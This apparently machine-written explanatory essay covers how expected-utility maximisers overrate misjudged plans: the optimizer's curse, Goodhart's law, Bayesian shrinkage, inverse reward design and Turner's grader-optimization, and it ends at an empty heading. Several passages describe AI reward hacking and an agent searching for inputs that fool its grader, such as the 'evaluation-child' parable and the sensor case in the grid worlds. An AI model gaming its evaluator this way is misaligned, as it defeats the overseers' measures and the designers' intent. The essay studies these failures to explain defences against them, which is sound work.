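# Uncertainty, Capable Planning and Bounded Utility as Defences Against Evaluation Errors in Maximising Agents

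## How a maximising agent comes to choose a plan it has misjudged

Decision theory describes a rational agent as one that assigns a number to each available course of action and takes the one with the highest number. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long used this description as a template for machines that pursue goals. But the numbers are estimates, and some of them are too high. An option can rank first because it is good or because the agent has overrated it, so choosing the highest number favours overrated options as well as good ones. The agent therefore tends to choose an option that is worth less than it expected, and sometimes one that is worse than an option it passed over.

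In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, this weakness is a standard reason to expect trouble from a very capable goal-seeking system, even one whose designers got its goals nearly right. Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is built into maximising or whether a well-made agent would avoid it.

### Plans, outcomes and evaluations

A *plan* is any course of action the agent could take, including a long sequence of actions. An *outcome* is the state or history of the world that results. The agent's *world model* predicts outcomes: for each plan, it supplies the probability of every outcome that might follow. The agent's *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Expected utility combines the two:

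EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

A plan's expected utility is the sum, over all the outcomes it could lead to, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. Suppose a plan leads with probability 0.9 to an outcome worth 6 and with probability 0.1 to an outcome worth −4. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5. A *maximiser* calculates the expected utility of every plan it considers and carries out the plan with the highest value, an operation that mathematicians write as argmax.

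A plan's *evaluation* is the number the agent assigns to it. Its *true value* is the number it should get by the standard the designers intended, given how the world really works. The *evaluation error* is the difference between the two, and it has three sources.

First, the agent can predict outcomes wrongly. If the bad outcome in the plan above has a probability of 0.5, the plan is worth 1. An agent whose world model puts that probability at 0.1 will value the plan at 5.

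A utility function can also misscore outcomes. Suppose the agent's predictions are now perfect, but its utility function assigns −4 to the bad outcome, which the designers regard as a disaster worth −44. The true value is again 1 and the evaluation again 5. Better forecasting would not help, because the agent already foresees the disaster correctly but gives it too little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces this worry to an assumption that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put forward in 2009 and that underlies much of the case for AI danger. In his sense, human value is "fragile" if optimising the world for a slightly altered description of that value produces a world that is not valuable by the original description. Descriptions of human values are likely to contain errors, because the values themselves are hard to determine. The same paper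 cites Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that an irrational agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone.

The last source of error is approximate computation. A real agent cannot add up every outcome of every plan, so it takes shortcuts. An agent that considers only the more likely branch of the little plan will estimate its expected utility as 6, although the agent's own world model and utility function imply 5.

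Machine-learning theory has a similar breakdown for trained models. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a model's shortfall into approximation error (the network cannot represent the ideal function), estimation error (the training data are finite and skewed) and optimization error (training stops short of the best available solution). A badly specified objective is a separate fault. None of these three errors can be negative, so they cannot cancel, and Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none is zero. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail when an insect appeared against another background. Their three errors correspond only loosely to the three sources above, because they describe what training produces, whereas an evaluation is something an agent computes while planning. But the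 same conclusion applies, and an agent with no evaluation error at all is an idealisation.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent's evaluations are *unbiased* if, for any plan named in advance, the average error is zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when its evaluations are unbiased, an agent that picks the plan with the highest evaluation will, on average, overrate the plan it picks.

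In their simplest case there are three options, all worth exactly 0. The estimate of each is its true value plus an error from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the highest estimate then amounts to choosing the largest of three random draws, and the largest of three draws averages 0.85. The decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets 0. More options make it worse:

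| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last two come from a formula by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which gives the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as approximately (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The overrating grows slowly with the number of options, and going from 1,000 to a million raises it by only half. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows these diminishing returns with a simple upper bound, √(2 ln n). The overrating also scales with the width of the errors, so errors twice as wide double it.

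The result does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Call the top-rated option A and the truly best option B. A's evaluation is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's. So A's error, meaning its evaluation minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. Because the estimates are unbiased and B is the best option whatever they turn out to be, B's error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

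Smith and Winkler use the "true value" of an option to mean the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. This definition covers mistakes of prediction and computation, but not a utility function that misscores outcomes, because an unlimited analysis with the wrong utility function would still produce the wrong figure. Their theorem also holds for misscoring that is unbiased in the sense the theorem requires, but the errors in a badly written utility function need not be.

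The curse is easy to overlook in practice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) call it by its older name, the winner's curse, which comes from auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, they examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making that *Management Science* had published over a decade. All but two had evaluated their recommended policies in a way that is prone to the curse. The usual justifications were that the estimated models were accurate and well calibrated, that the data came from random assignment, that the family of models was the right one, or that the analysts had split their sample. Bastani and colleagues show that large spurious benefits can appear even when all of these hold.

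The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, with standard normal errors as before. At a distance of 1, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 on average and is the best option 73% of the time. At a distance of 3, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 and 0.00 at these distances, so the curse fades more slowly than it reported. The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. If an oil company has overestimated the size of a field, all its plans for developing that field look too good, and choosing among them adds less overrating than choosing among options with independent errors.

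### When the curse does harm

Disappointment does not by itself make the outcome worse. If three options are each worth 0, a decision-maker who expected 0.85 from the chosen one would have received 0 from any of them. When the options' values are spaced 1 apart, the same overoptimistic procedure finds the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. An agent could even rank plans without estimating how good they are. It could not be disappointed, but it would make the same choices as a maximiser with the same ranking. The outcome for the people affected depends on which plan the agent picks, and overestimating every plan by the same amount does not change the pick.

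Maximising does harm when the agent judges some plans much less accurately than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, gives an example. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labelled with an estimate of how many. The first label is exact and reads 50. For each of the other nine, somebody rolled two twenty-sided dice, subtracted one from the other and added the difference to the true count. These labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A maximiser takes the box marked 60, but all nine contain 45 coins, so it ends up with five fewer than the first box held. Every estimate was unbiased, but less accurate estimates are more likely to be far too high, and a maximiser picks the highest.

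An agent that plans in the real world faces the same situation on a larger scale. It knows some plans well, because it or others have tried them often, and it can think of a vast number that nobody has tried. Suppose an agent has ten familiar plans, each worth 5, which it evaluates exactly, and can also think of a million unfamiliar ones. The true values of the unfamiliar plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so most are mediocre and a few are quite good. The agent's evaluation of each unfamiliar plan is its true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

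The variances of independent variables add, so the evaluations of the unfamiliar plans have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. The highest of a million normal draws lies about 4.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top evaluation is therefore about 4.87 × 2.24, or 10.9.

True differences between the plans account for one fifth of the variance in the evaluations, and errors account for the other four fifths. With normal distributions, the same split holds on average for any single evaluation, so a plan rated 10.9 has an expected true value of about 2.2 (10.9 ÷ 5) and an expected error of about 8.7. The maximiser compares 10.9 with the 5 that the familiar plans would certainly yield, rejects the familiar plans, and gets 2.2 on average.

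The highest true value among the million unfamiliar plans averages about 4.87, slightly less than the value of any familiar plan, and in roughly three cases out of four no unfamiliar plan is worth more than 5. Yet about 12,700 of them have evaluations above 5. The chance that the plan the agent picks is really worth more than 5 is below one in a thousand. The problem doesn't require a million plans, because the highest evaluation among only fifty unfamiliar plans already averages about 5.

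The agent judges all million unfamiliar plans with the same accuracy, so the top-rated one is the best bet among them, with an expected value of 2.2 against an average of 0. The agent's mistake is to compare that plan's noisy evaluation of 10.9 with an exact 5 as if they were equally reliable. How much it loses depends on how badly it judges plans that are unlike anything it has tried. The example assumes that its errors on these plans vary twice as much as the plans' true values. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the top unfamiliar plan would have an evaluation of about 5.4 and an expected true value of about 4.4, and the agent would lose little.

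### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is an older description of the same problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An agent's utility function is such a measure, a *proxy* that the designers could write down or train in place of what they really want. Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse, since an agent that optimises a proxy seeks out the cases where the proxy is higher than the true value.

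*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that the popular version of the law treats as one. In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. The agent with a million unfamiliar plans is a pure case of this. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form the simplest of the effects, and the most fundamental because any inexact measure produces it.

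The *extremal* form arises when selection leads to states unlike those in which anyone has checked the proxy. The proxy may track the goal closely in ordinary cases, but its most extreme values occur outside them. Sometimes the learned relationship was always too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Sometimes the world behaves differently past some boundary. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed well in normal weather may read too low in a wind stronger than it was built for, and anyone using its readings to estimate storm damage will then get the estimate wrong.

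AI training now provides examples of this. Developers commonly train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then train another system to get high scores from it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern. High scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. For those outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial features that used to accompany quality.

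In the *adversarial* form, a second agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. A fraudster who knows how an automated investor rates companies can build one that rates superbly and is worth nothing. It can also happen when the people in charge create the second agent's motive themselves, by rewarding it for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. (They also describe a *causal* form, in which somebody intervenes on the measure directly and breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises the grades and the pupils learn no more than before.)

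These differences affect what could protect a maximiser. Regressional error is noise, and an agent that knows its spread can allow for it. Extremal error is harder to allow for, because the agent would have to learn its usual size from experience of ordinary cases. Adversarial error is deliberate, since somebody is looking for mistakes and will put them where the agent's evaluation is weakest.

Defenders of three different properties each think theirs would stop an agent from giving up a sure 5 for an expected 2.2. The first property is probabilistic belief about outcomes. On this view, an agent that treats its evaluations as uncertain evidence would lower the 10.9 before comparing it with the value of any other plan. The second is capable planning, on the view that a planner clever enough to find the strange plan is also clever enough to foresee that it judges such plans poorly. The third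 is a bounded utility function, whose values cannot exceed a fixed limit, so that no plan, however badly misjudged, can look enormously better than a good ordinary one. The opposing view is that the fault lies in argmax itself.

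## The case that an agent's own uncertainty protects it

On the Bayesian view, the agent that gives up a sure 5 for an expected 2.2 makes the mistake of treating its evaluations as accurate, and it can keep maximising once it accounts for their errors. The *AISC team report*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the general claim that Goodhart's law is no problem for an agent with correct beliefs about how closely its proxy approximates the true utility function.

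### Correcting evaluations before choosing

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy in the same paper that described the curse. Before evaluating any plans, the agent has a *prior*, a probability distribution over their true values. It also needs a description of how accurate its evaluations are. After evaluating the plans, it uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence) to turn the prior into a *posterior*, the distribution over true values given those evaluations. The agent then ranks the plans by their posterior means instead of their raw evaluations.

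An agent that does this correctly has an expected disappointment of zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the full proof. Let V be the whole list of evaluations, μᵢ the true value of plan i, mᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] its posterior mean, and k the plan with the highest posterior mean.

1. Hold V fixed. The agent calculates the posterior means from V, and it chooses k by comparing them, so mₖ and k are now fixed too.
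2. Given V, the expected true value of plan k is E[μₖ | V]. By definition, that is mₖ.
3. The expected disappointment given V is therefore mₖ − E[μₖ | V] = mₖ − mₖ = 0.
4. This holds for every possible V, so the average over all of them is also zero.

This does not contradict the theorem that even unbiased evaluations lead to disappointment, because the two results average over different things. An unbiased evaluation is right on average over many evaluations of a plan with a given true value, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over the true values that could lie behind a given set of evaluations. The agent knows its evaluations but not the true values, so it needs the second kind of average. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this "proper conditioning".

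The corrected agent also chooses at least as well, in expectation, as any other rule that uses the same evaluations. If another rule picks plan j, the expected true value of j is mⱼ, which cannot exceed mₖ because k has the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that Smith and Winkler did not directly address whether the correction improves choices, which matters more than disappointment if the aim is to protect the people affected.

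### Shrinkage in the running example

When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple form:

posterior mean = prior mean + s × (evaluation − prior mean)

s = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Statisticians call the adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls each evaluation towards the prior mean. If the evaluations contain no error, s is 1 and they stay as they are. As the errors grow, s falls towards 0 and the agent relies more on what it believed beforehand.

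The million unfamiliar plans have a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, so s = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The agent therefore adjusts the top evaluation from 10.9 to 0.2 × 10.9 ≈ 2.2. It evaluates its ten familiar plans exactly, so they keep their value of 5. The agent takes a familiar plan because 5 is greater than 2.2.

An unfamiliar plan would need an evaluation above 25 to win, and the highest evaluation among a million such plans averages only 10.9. But the correction is not just a general bias towards familiar plans. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, s would be 0.8 and an evaluation above 6.25 would be enough. About one search in a hundred would find such a plan, and the agent would be right to choose it.

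The formula does not include the number of plans, so given the same prior, 10.9 shrinks to 2.2 whether the agent has considered fifty plans or a million. An agent choosing among its own plans already has all the evaluations, so it learns nothing new from the fact that one of them came out highest. This differs from the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders have to allow for the number of rivals. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse* explains that a bidder who estimates the prize's value from private information alone will bid too much, because winning reveals that everyone else's information was less favourable.

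Shrinkage makes the agent undervalue unfamiliar plans that really are good. An unfamiliar plan worth 4 gets an evaluation of 4 on average, which the correction reduces to 0.8. If any of the million plans is worth more than 5, the agent will almost certainly pass it over, because it cannot distinguish that plan from the thousands that only look as good.

All of this assumes that the agent's prior matches the real spread of true values. The agent can estimate its prior from the evaluations themselves, which is called *hierarchical* modelling. Smith and Winkler suggested this method, and Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Andrew Gelman independently published a similar approach to decision trees a year later. In the example of the ten boxes of gold coins, the nine labels altered with dice average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The difference between two twenty-sided dice has a variance of 66.5,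 which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So s is roughly 5 ÷ 71.5, or 0.07, and the label reading 60 shrinks to about 49.4. That is just below the first box's exact label of 50, so the corrected chooser takes the first box, which does hold the most coins. The margin is small, and nine labels are enough for only a rough estimate of the spread.

An agent can also learn how accurate its evaluations are by trying some plans and comparing the results with what it expected. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* cites a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1965 and attributed to Alan Turing. According to the theorem, an experiment's result favours the true hypothesis over its rivals on average, when the strength of evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Single results can mislead, but an agent whose hypotheses include the true one should expect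 evidence to move it towards that hypothesis.

### What the agent is uncertain about

An agent can be uncertain about what a plan will lead to, how accurate its own evaluation of the plan is, or which utility function is right. These kinds of uncertainty do not give the same protection. Every expected-utility maximiser already accounts for uncertainty about outcomes, because its world model supplies probabilities, but this does not correct a utility function that misscores an outcome.

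Suppose the designers want diamonds and regard glass as worthless. Their agent's utility function scores real diamonds at 50 but, by mistake, scores cut glass at 100. Anything else scores 0. Plan A has a 90% chance of producing real diamonds, so its expected utility is 45. Plan B has a 60% chance of producing glass, so its expected utility is 60. The agent knows that B would probably produce glass, not diamonds, and chooses it because the utility function scores glass higher.

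Suppose a better world model lets the agent find a more reliable way to carry out plan B, raising the chance of glass from 60% to 95%. B's expected utility rises to 95 and its lead over A grows from 15 to 50, so the agent prefers B more strongly even though B's true value is still 0.

The other two kinds of doubt can correct it. Suppose the agent has learned that its scores for things people rarely asked it to judge are mostly noise, so it multiplies them by 0.2. Glass then scores 20 and plan B is worth 19. Or suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its score for glass is right and a 60% chance that the right utility function gives glass 0. Glass then scores 40 on average and plan B is worth 38.

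| What the agent allows for | Plan A (diamonds) | Plan B (glass) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about outcomes, 60% chance of glass | 45 | 60 |
| Doubt about outcomes, 95% chance of glass | 45 | 95 |
| The same, with the score for glass shrunk to 20 | 45 | 19 |
| The same, with 40% confidence in the score for glass | 45 | 38 |
| *True value* | *45* | *0* |

An agent that is better at getting glass needs more doubt about its utility function to be equally safe. With a 60% chance of success, it chooses plan B only if it is more than 75% confident in its scoring. With a 95% chance, 47% confidence is enough.

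### Doubt about the evaluation itself

Luke Muehlhauser brought Smith and Winkler's remedy to readers interested in AI risk in 2011, with *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. He was writing about human decision-makers, including an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected return, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, facing a calculation that some intervention against AI risk has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser thought both had reason to be sceptical, and that they could use Bayes' rule to work out how sceptical to be.

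His readers asked whether the correction ever changes a decision or only lowers expectations. If every evaluation is equally reliable and the agent has the same prior for every plan, shrinkage pulls all the evaluations towards the same prior mean without changing their order. The order changes when some evaluations are more reliable than others, as with the boxes and the familiar and unfamiliar plans. Another reader recommended spending further effort on checking the options that look best, to try to prove them worse than they seem.

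A second, independent evaluation helps even without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if one set of unbiased estimates picks the winner and another set values it, the second valuation is right on average. In the running example, a fresh evaluation of the plan rated 10.9 would average 2.2, and it would exceed 5 only about one time in ten. Machine learning already uses this idea. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of each action, inflates those values because it repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it.

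The second evaluation has to make different mistakes from the first. An agent that re-evaluates plan B with the same utility function will score glass at 100 every time.

### A distribution over utility functions

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, wanted the agent to treat what its designers told it as information about what they value. In the usual setting for Goodhart's law, a manager and an employee both roughly know the goal, and the manager needs a measure to check the employee's work. With an AI system, the difficulty is defining the goal, so designers can give the agent their best attempt at a utility function along with an account of how wrong it is likely to be.

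In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point for each turn it takes. The designers see that its shortest route runs over a baby, so they add a 100-point penalty for hitting it. The robot then avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had not mentioned. They could keep adding a rule after each accident indefinitely. Armstrong instead has the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From labelled examples, it estimates that people care about one object in six and value each a tenth as much as a baby. A route that takes nine turns and runs over two unknown objects then has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3, which the robot compares with the scores of longer routes that do less damage.

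The robot can also correct for its instructors' overconfidence. Suppose they first say they value one object in twelve, revise this to one in nine after some breakages, and then settle on one in six. Their later complaints show that they really value one in three. A robot that has noticed this pattern can assume one in three from the start, and on a new grid it will risk crushing one unknown object instead of two.

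Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, asked how the robot could discover a mistake in something the designers had expressed no doubt about. He also objected that an agent that never settles what people value might waste enormous resources on things they might want but don't. Armstrong replied that the doubt would never fully go away, and that it could be worth accepting a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing with full confidence.

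Some doubts about the utility function don't change what an agent does. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows its proxy and believes that the true utility equals the proxy plus an unknown correction. If every correction is exactly as likely as its opposite, they cancel, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts. Shrinkage avoids this result because it assumes that evaluations scatter around the true value, so a very high evaluation probably includes a positive error. In Armstrong's case, the true value scatters around the proxy, so the agent has no reason to expect a high score to be too high.

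The agent needs to know which way its proxy tends to fail, and Armstrong argues that people usually do know. If the designers of a nail factory tell a powerful agent to make straight pieces of metal, it will turn everything into straight pieces of metal and make few real nails. Hardly anyone would expect the opposite error, in which pursuing the proxy raises the true goal even faster than the proxy itself. So the designers can tell the agent that doing nothing special would be better than maximising the proxy. This rules out many of the possible corrections to the proxy that had cancelled out the others. The more the agent could raise the proxy, the larger the hidden loss must be to make this true, so the information constrains powerful agents most. A commenter doubted that one such fact would go far, because it counts only against the plan that maximises the proxy, and the agent could look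 for another that scores almost as high and does just as much harm.

### When going all in is right

Armstrong argues that an agent unsure between two goals can be right to concentrate on one, although people often expect it to divide its effort and take it as a sign of Goodhart's law when it doesn't. In Armstrong's example, a robot stands in a row of three squares and moves at most one square per turn. One possible reward function gives a point for each turn in the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and 49.9% to the right, and it cannot find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

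Ignoring the right reward over a difference of 0.2 percentage points seems unfair, but a designer whose true goal is the right square would choose this policy, even knowing that the robot might go left, if the choice had to be made before knowing which reward the robot will come to think likelier. If the chances are even, a robot that pursues only the likelier reward will earn the designer half a point per turn on average. A robot that keeps walking from one end to the other spends half its time in the middle and earns a quarter of a point.

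Armstrong lists several conditions that the argument needs. The agent must maximise the average over all the reward functions instead of following only the most likely one. The two rules lead to the same choice for the simple robot, but to different choices if there is another square that gives 0.7 points under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. That square is worth about 0.60 on average, against 0.501 for the left square, so an agent that averages will go there and both possible designers will get something.

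The agent must also give the true reward function a fair share of the probability. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to guarantee. Learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, and human values are probably complicated, so the true function may get less probability than a crude substitute, or may not be among the functions the agent considers. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* focuses on the second possibility, called a failure of *realizability*.

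The true function must also be about as easy to satisfy as its rivals. Raising a variable labelled "flourishing lives", for example, may be easier than giving people flourishing lives. If two functions are equally likely and the agent can score 1,000 on one and only 10 on the other, it will put nearly all its effort into the first. Armstrong proposes rescaling the functions so that their best achievable scores are comparable, but he grants that every known way of doing this introduces distortions.

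The outcome can be worse when the possible goals conflict. If a plan yields 1.5 under the more likely function and −0.1 under the other, the robot still chooses it because of its average value, and a designer who holds the less likely goal ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Finally, the agent must allow for the diminishing returns common in human values, which the simple robot's rewards lack.

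### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent that uses a distribution over utility functions must first obtain one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agent can infer it from the reward function that the designer wrote and the circumstances in which she wrote it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function does not penalise, and if it follows that function literally, it drives straight through.

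Their method assumes that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour *in the training environment*. Each route has features, such as the number of dirt, grass or lava squares it crosses, and a reward function gives each feature a weight. For any candidate set of true weights, the robot works out how well Alice's stated reward would have made it behave in training, judged by those weights:

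P(stated reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the stated reward earns in training)

β is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each set of true weights, given the reward function Alice wrote. Calculating this exactly is hard because the robot would have to plan its behaviour under every reward function she might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

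The training environment contained no lava, so Alice's choice of reward function is equally consistent with a true lava weight of −10 or +10. The robot can infer much about grass from her reward function but nothing about lava. The robot is therefore most uncertain where nobody has tested the reward, which is also where an extremal Goodhart error would occur.

Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that going round loses four extra points and that the robot considers lava weights of −10 and +10 equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava to avoid losing the four points. As in the earlier symmetric case, opposite errors cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a *risk-averse* planner, which draws several sets of weights from the posterior and prefers routes that do acceptably under all of them. Crossing could lose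 10 points and going round loses only 4, so the robot goes round.

They tested the combination in small grid worlds, where it substantially outperformed a robot that took the stated reward literally. It also avoided a form of reward hacking. During training, two sensors had always given matching readings for the target, but in the test some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to squares that registered as the target on the sensor its reward relied on, while the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both. In harder versions, the cautious robot had to work from raw features, with no ready-made label for lava, and it still avoided the unfamiliar terrain.

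A robot that avoids everything new will miss useful options unless it can ask a human about them. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot ask a human which of several reward functions works best in each of a batch of environments. The answers narrow the robot's posterior over reward functions, which it carries into the next batch, where there may be new features. Until it learns about those features, it plans cautiously, maximising either the worst reward in its sample or the average reward minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that the method adapts quickly to new features and is more efficient and accurate than an earlier one that asked its questions in a single environment, but the experiments used small grids of 12 by 12 squares.

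Armstrong later argued against planning for the worst case. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he describes an agent that judges every plan by whichever possible utility function rates it lowest. If one of these functions already has a very low value, the agent will sacrifice almost any amount of value under the others for a tiny chance of raising it. He prefers to put the reasons for caution into the probability distribution over utility functions and then maximise the average. In the lava example, there is little reason to think +10 as likely as −10, because terrain that a robot has never seen may damage it but will seldom benefit it. If the possible weights are −10 and 0, with equal probability, the average is −5, and a plain expected-reward maximiser gives up four points to go round the lava.

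Armstrong's proposal keeps argmax and relies entirely on what the designers and the agent manage to include in the distribution over utility functions. He accepts that a Goodhart problem will remain whenever they leave out a variable that matters. For example, an agent whose possible utility functions depend only on world GDP and human survival will give no weight to human happiness, however it divides its probability among them.

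## The case that a capable planner avoids its own errors

The Bayesian agent finds the plan rated 10.9 and then corrects the rating. A capable planner might instead decline to run the search that turns up such plans. An agent also decides how to look for plans, and it can predict the results of that decision as it can for any other.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed this idea in a series of essays in 2022. One of his readers illustrated it with a short program that lists every possible plan, predicts what each would lead to, and returns the one with the highest rating. For each plan X, the program works out what would happen if it carried out X. It never works out what would happen if it chose plans by method Y. An agent that also made the second calculation could reason as follows:

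1. A list of every possible plan includes some that the agent's own evaluation gets badly wrong.
2. Taking the highest-rated plan on the list would tend to pick one of those.
3. That plan would probably do little for whatever the agent is trying to achieve.
4. The method therefore has poor expected results, and the agent should look for plans in another way.

Turner describes an agent that values diamonds and could study a plan that involves simulating a hostile superintelligence. If the agent worked through the plan, the simulated mind would persuade it that the plan yields an enormous number of diamonds, and the agent would give the plan the highest rating it can express. But the agent must first decide whether to work through the plan. It can predict that doing so would leave it deceived and short of diamonds, and Turner gives the decision to work through the plan a value of −1. The agent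 instead spends its time on better ways to synthesise diamonds and never calculates the enormous number.

Turner's rough sketch of such a planner starts with a plan to do nothing. A learned model generates five possible changes to the plan, and the agent adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until none of the changes raises that number. The finished plan may include a further search by some other method. Turner thinks people plan in a similar way, and says he seldom considers more than three plans in one sitting.

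Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something had to pick those plans. The running example supports him. The best-rated of three unfamiliar plans is worth only about 0.4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the best-rated of a million, so a smaller search among the same plans does worse. A smaller search does help against a different kind of error. Suppose one of the million plans is rated 1,000 but is worth −100. A full search always picks it, while an agent that looks at three plans at random has three chances in a million of finding it. Turner is mainly concerned with such errors, which are rare among possible plans but enormous.

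### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner does not claim that cleverness protects every agent. In his parable, a mother wants her son to take school seriously, and she can (unrealistically) choose his motives. One possible son, *evaluation-child*, wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. He follows the plan that his mental model of her rates highest. Another, *value-child*, wants to work hard and behave well.

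At first, both boys study. Then evaluation-child becomes a little smarter and notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher, which makes her slightly overrate any plan that involves the teacher. He studies less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, he understands his model of her well enough to write out how it computes ratings, and he searches for inputs that break it. Turner imagines him covering a blackboard with strange symbols and tilting his head at a particular angle, because this scores 10 million in the model, while an honest day's work scores 8 or 9.

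Value-child has no use for the symbols because they wouldn't help with his schoolwork. If he acts on an overrated plan, he ends up working less hard than he wanted to, so the better he understands his own judgement, the more reason he has to avoid its weak points. Evaluation-child succeeds whenever he finds an overrated plan. Even if he reflects on his methods as carefully as value-child does, he will conclude that a method that finds overrated plans is excellent. Greater intelligence makes him worse by the mother's standard because it lets him find larger errors.

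Turner calls evaluation-child's design *grader-optimization*. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, another part, the grader, rates them, and the actor's main or only goal is a high rating. An agent can rate plans without being a grader-optimizer. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is using a grader, but he wants a good day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with a physical device. If the grader were defined as whatever Einstein would have thought of a plan after long study, the actor could still look for plans that would have fooled him. Turner doesn't object to rating an agent's behaviour during training, since an agent shaped by ratings may come to want something other than ratings.

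Turner's main complaint about the design is that its parts work against each other, because the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked. He cites a principle from Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, that designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to contain it. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He based these figures on personal judgement, without experiments.

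### An evaluator in both designs

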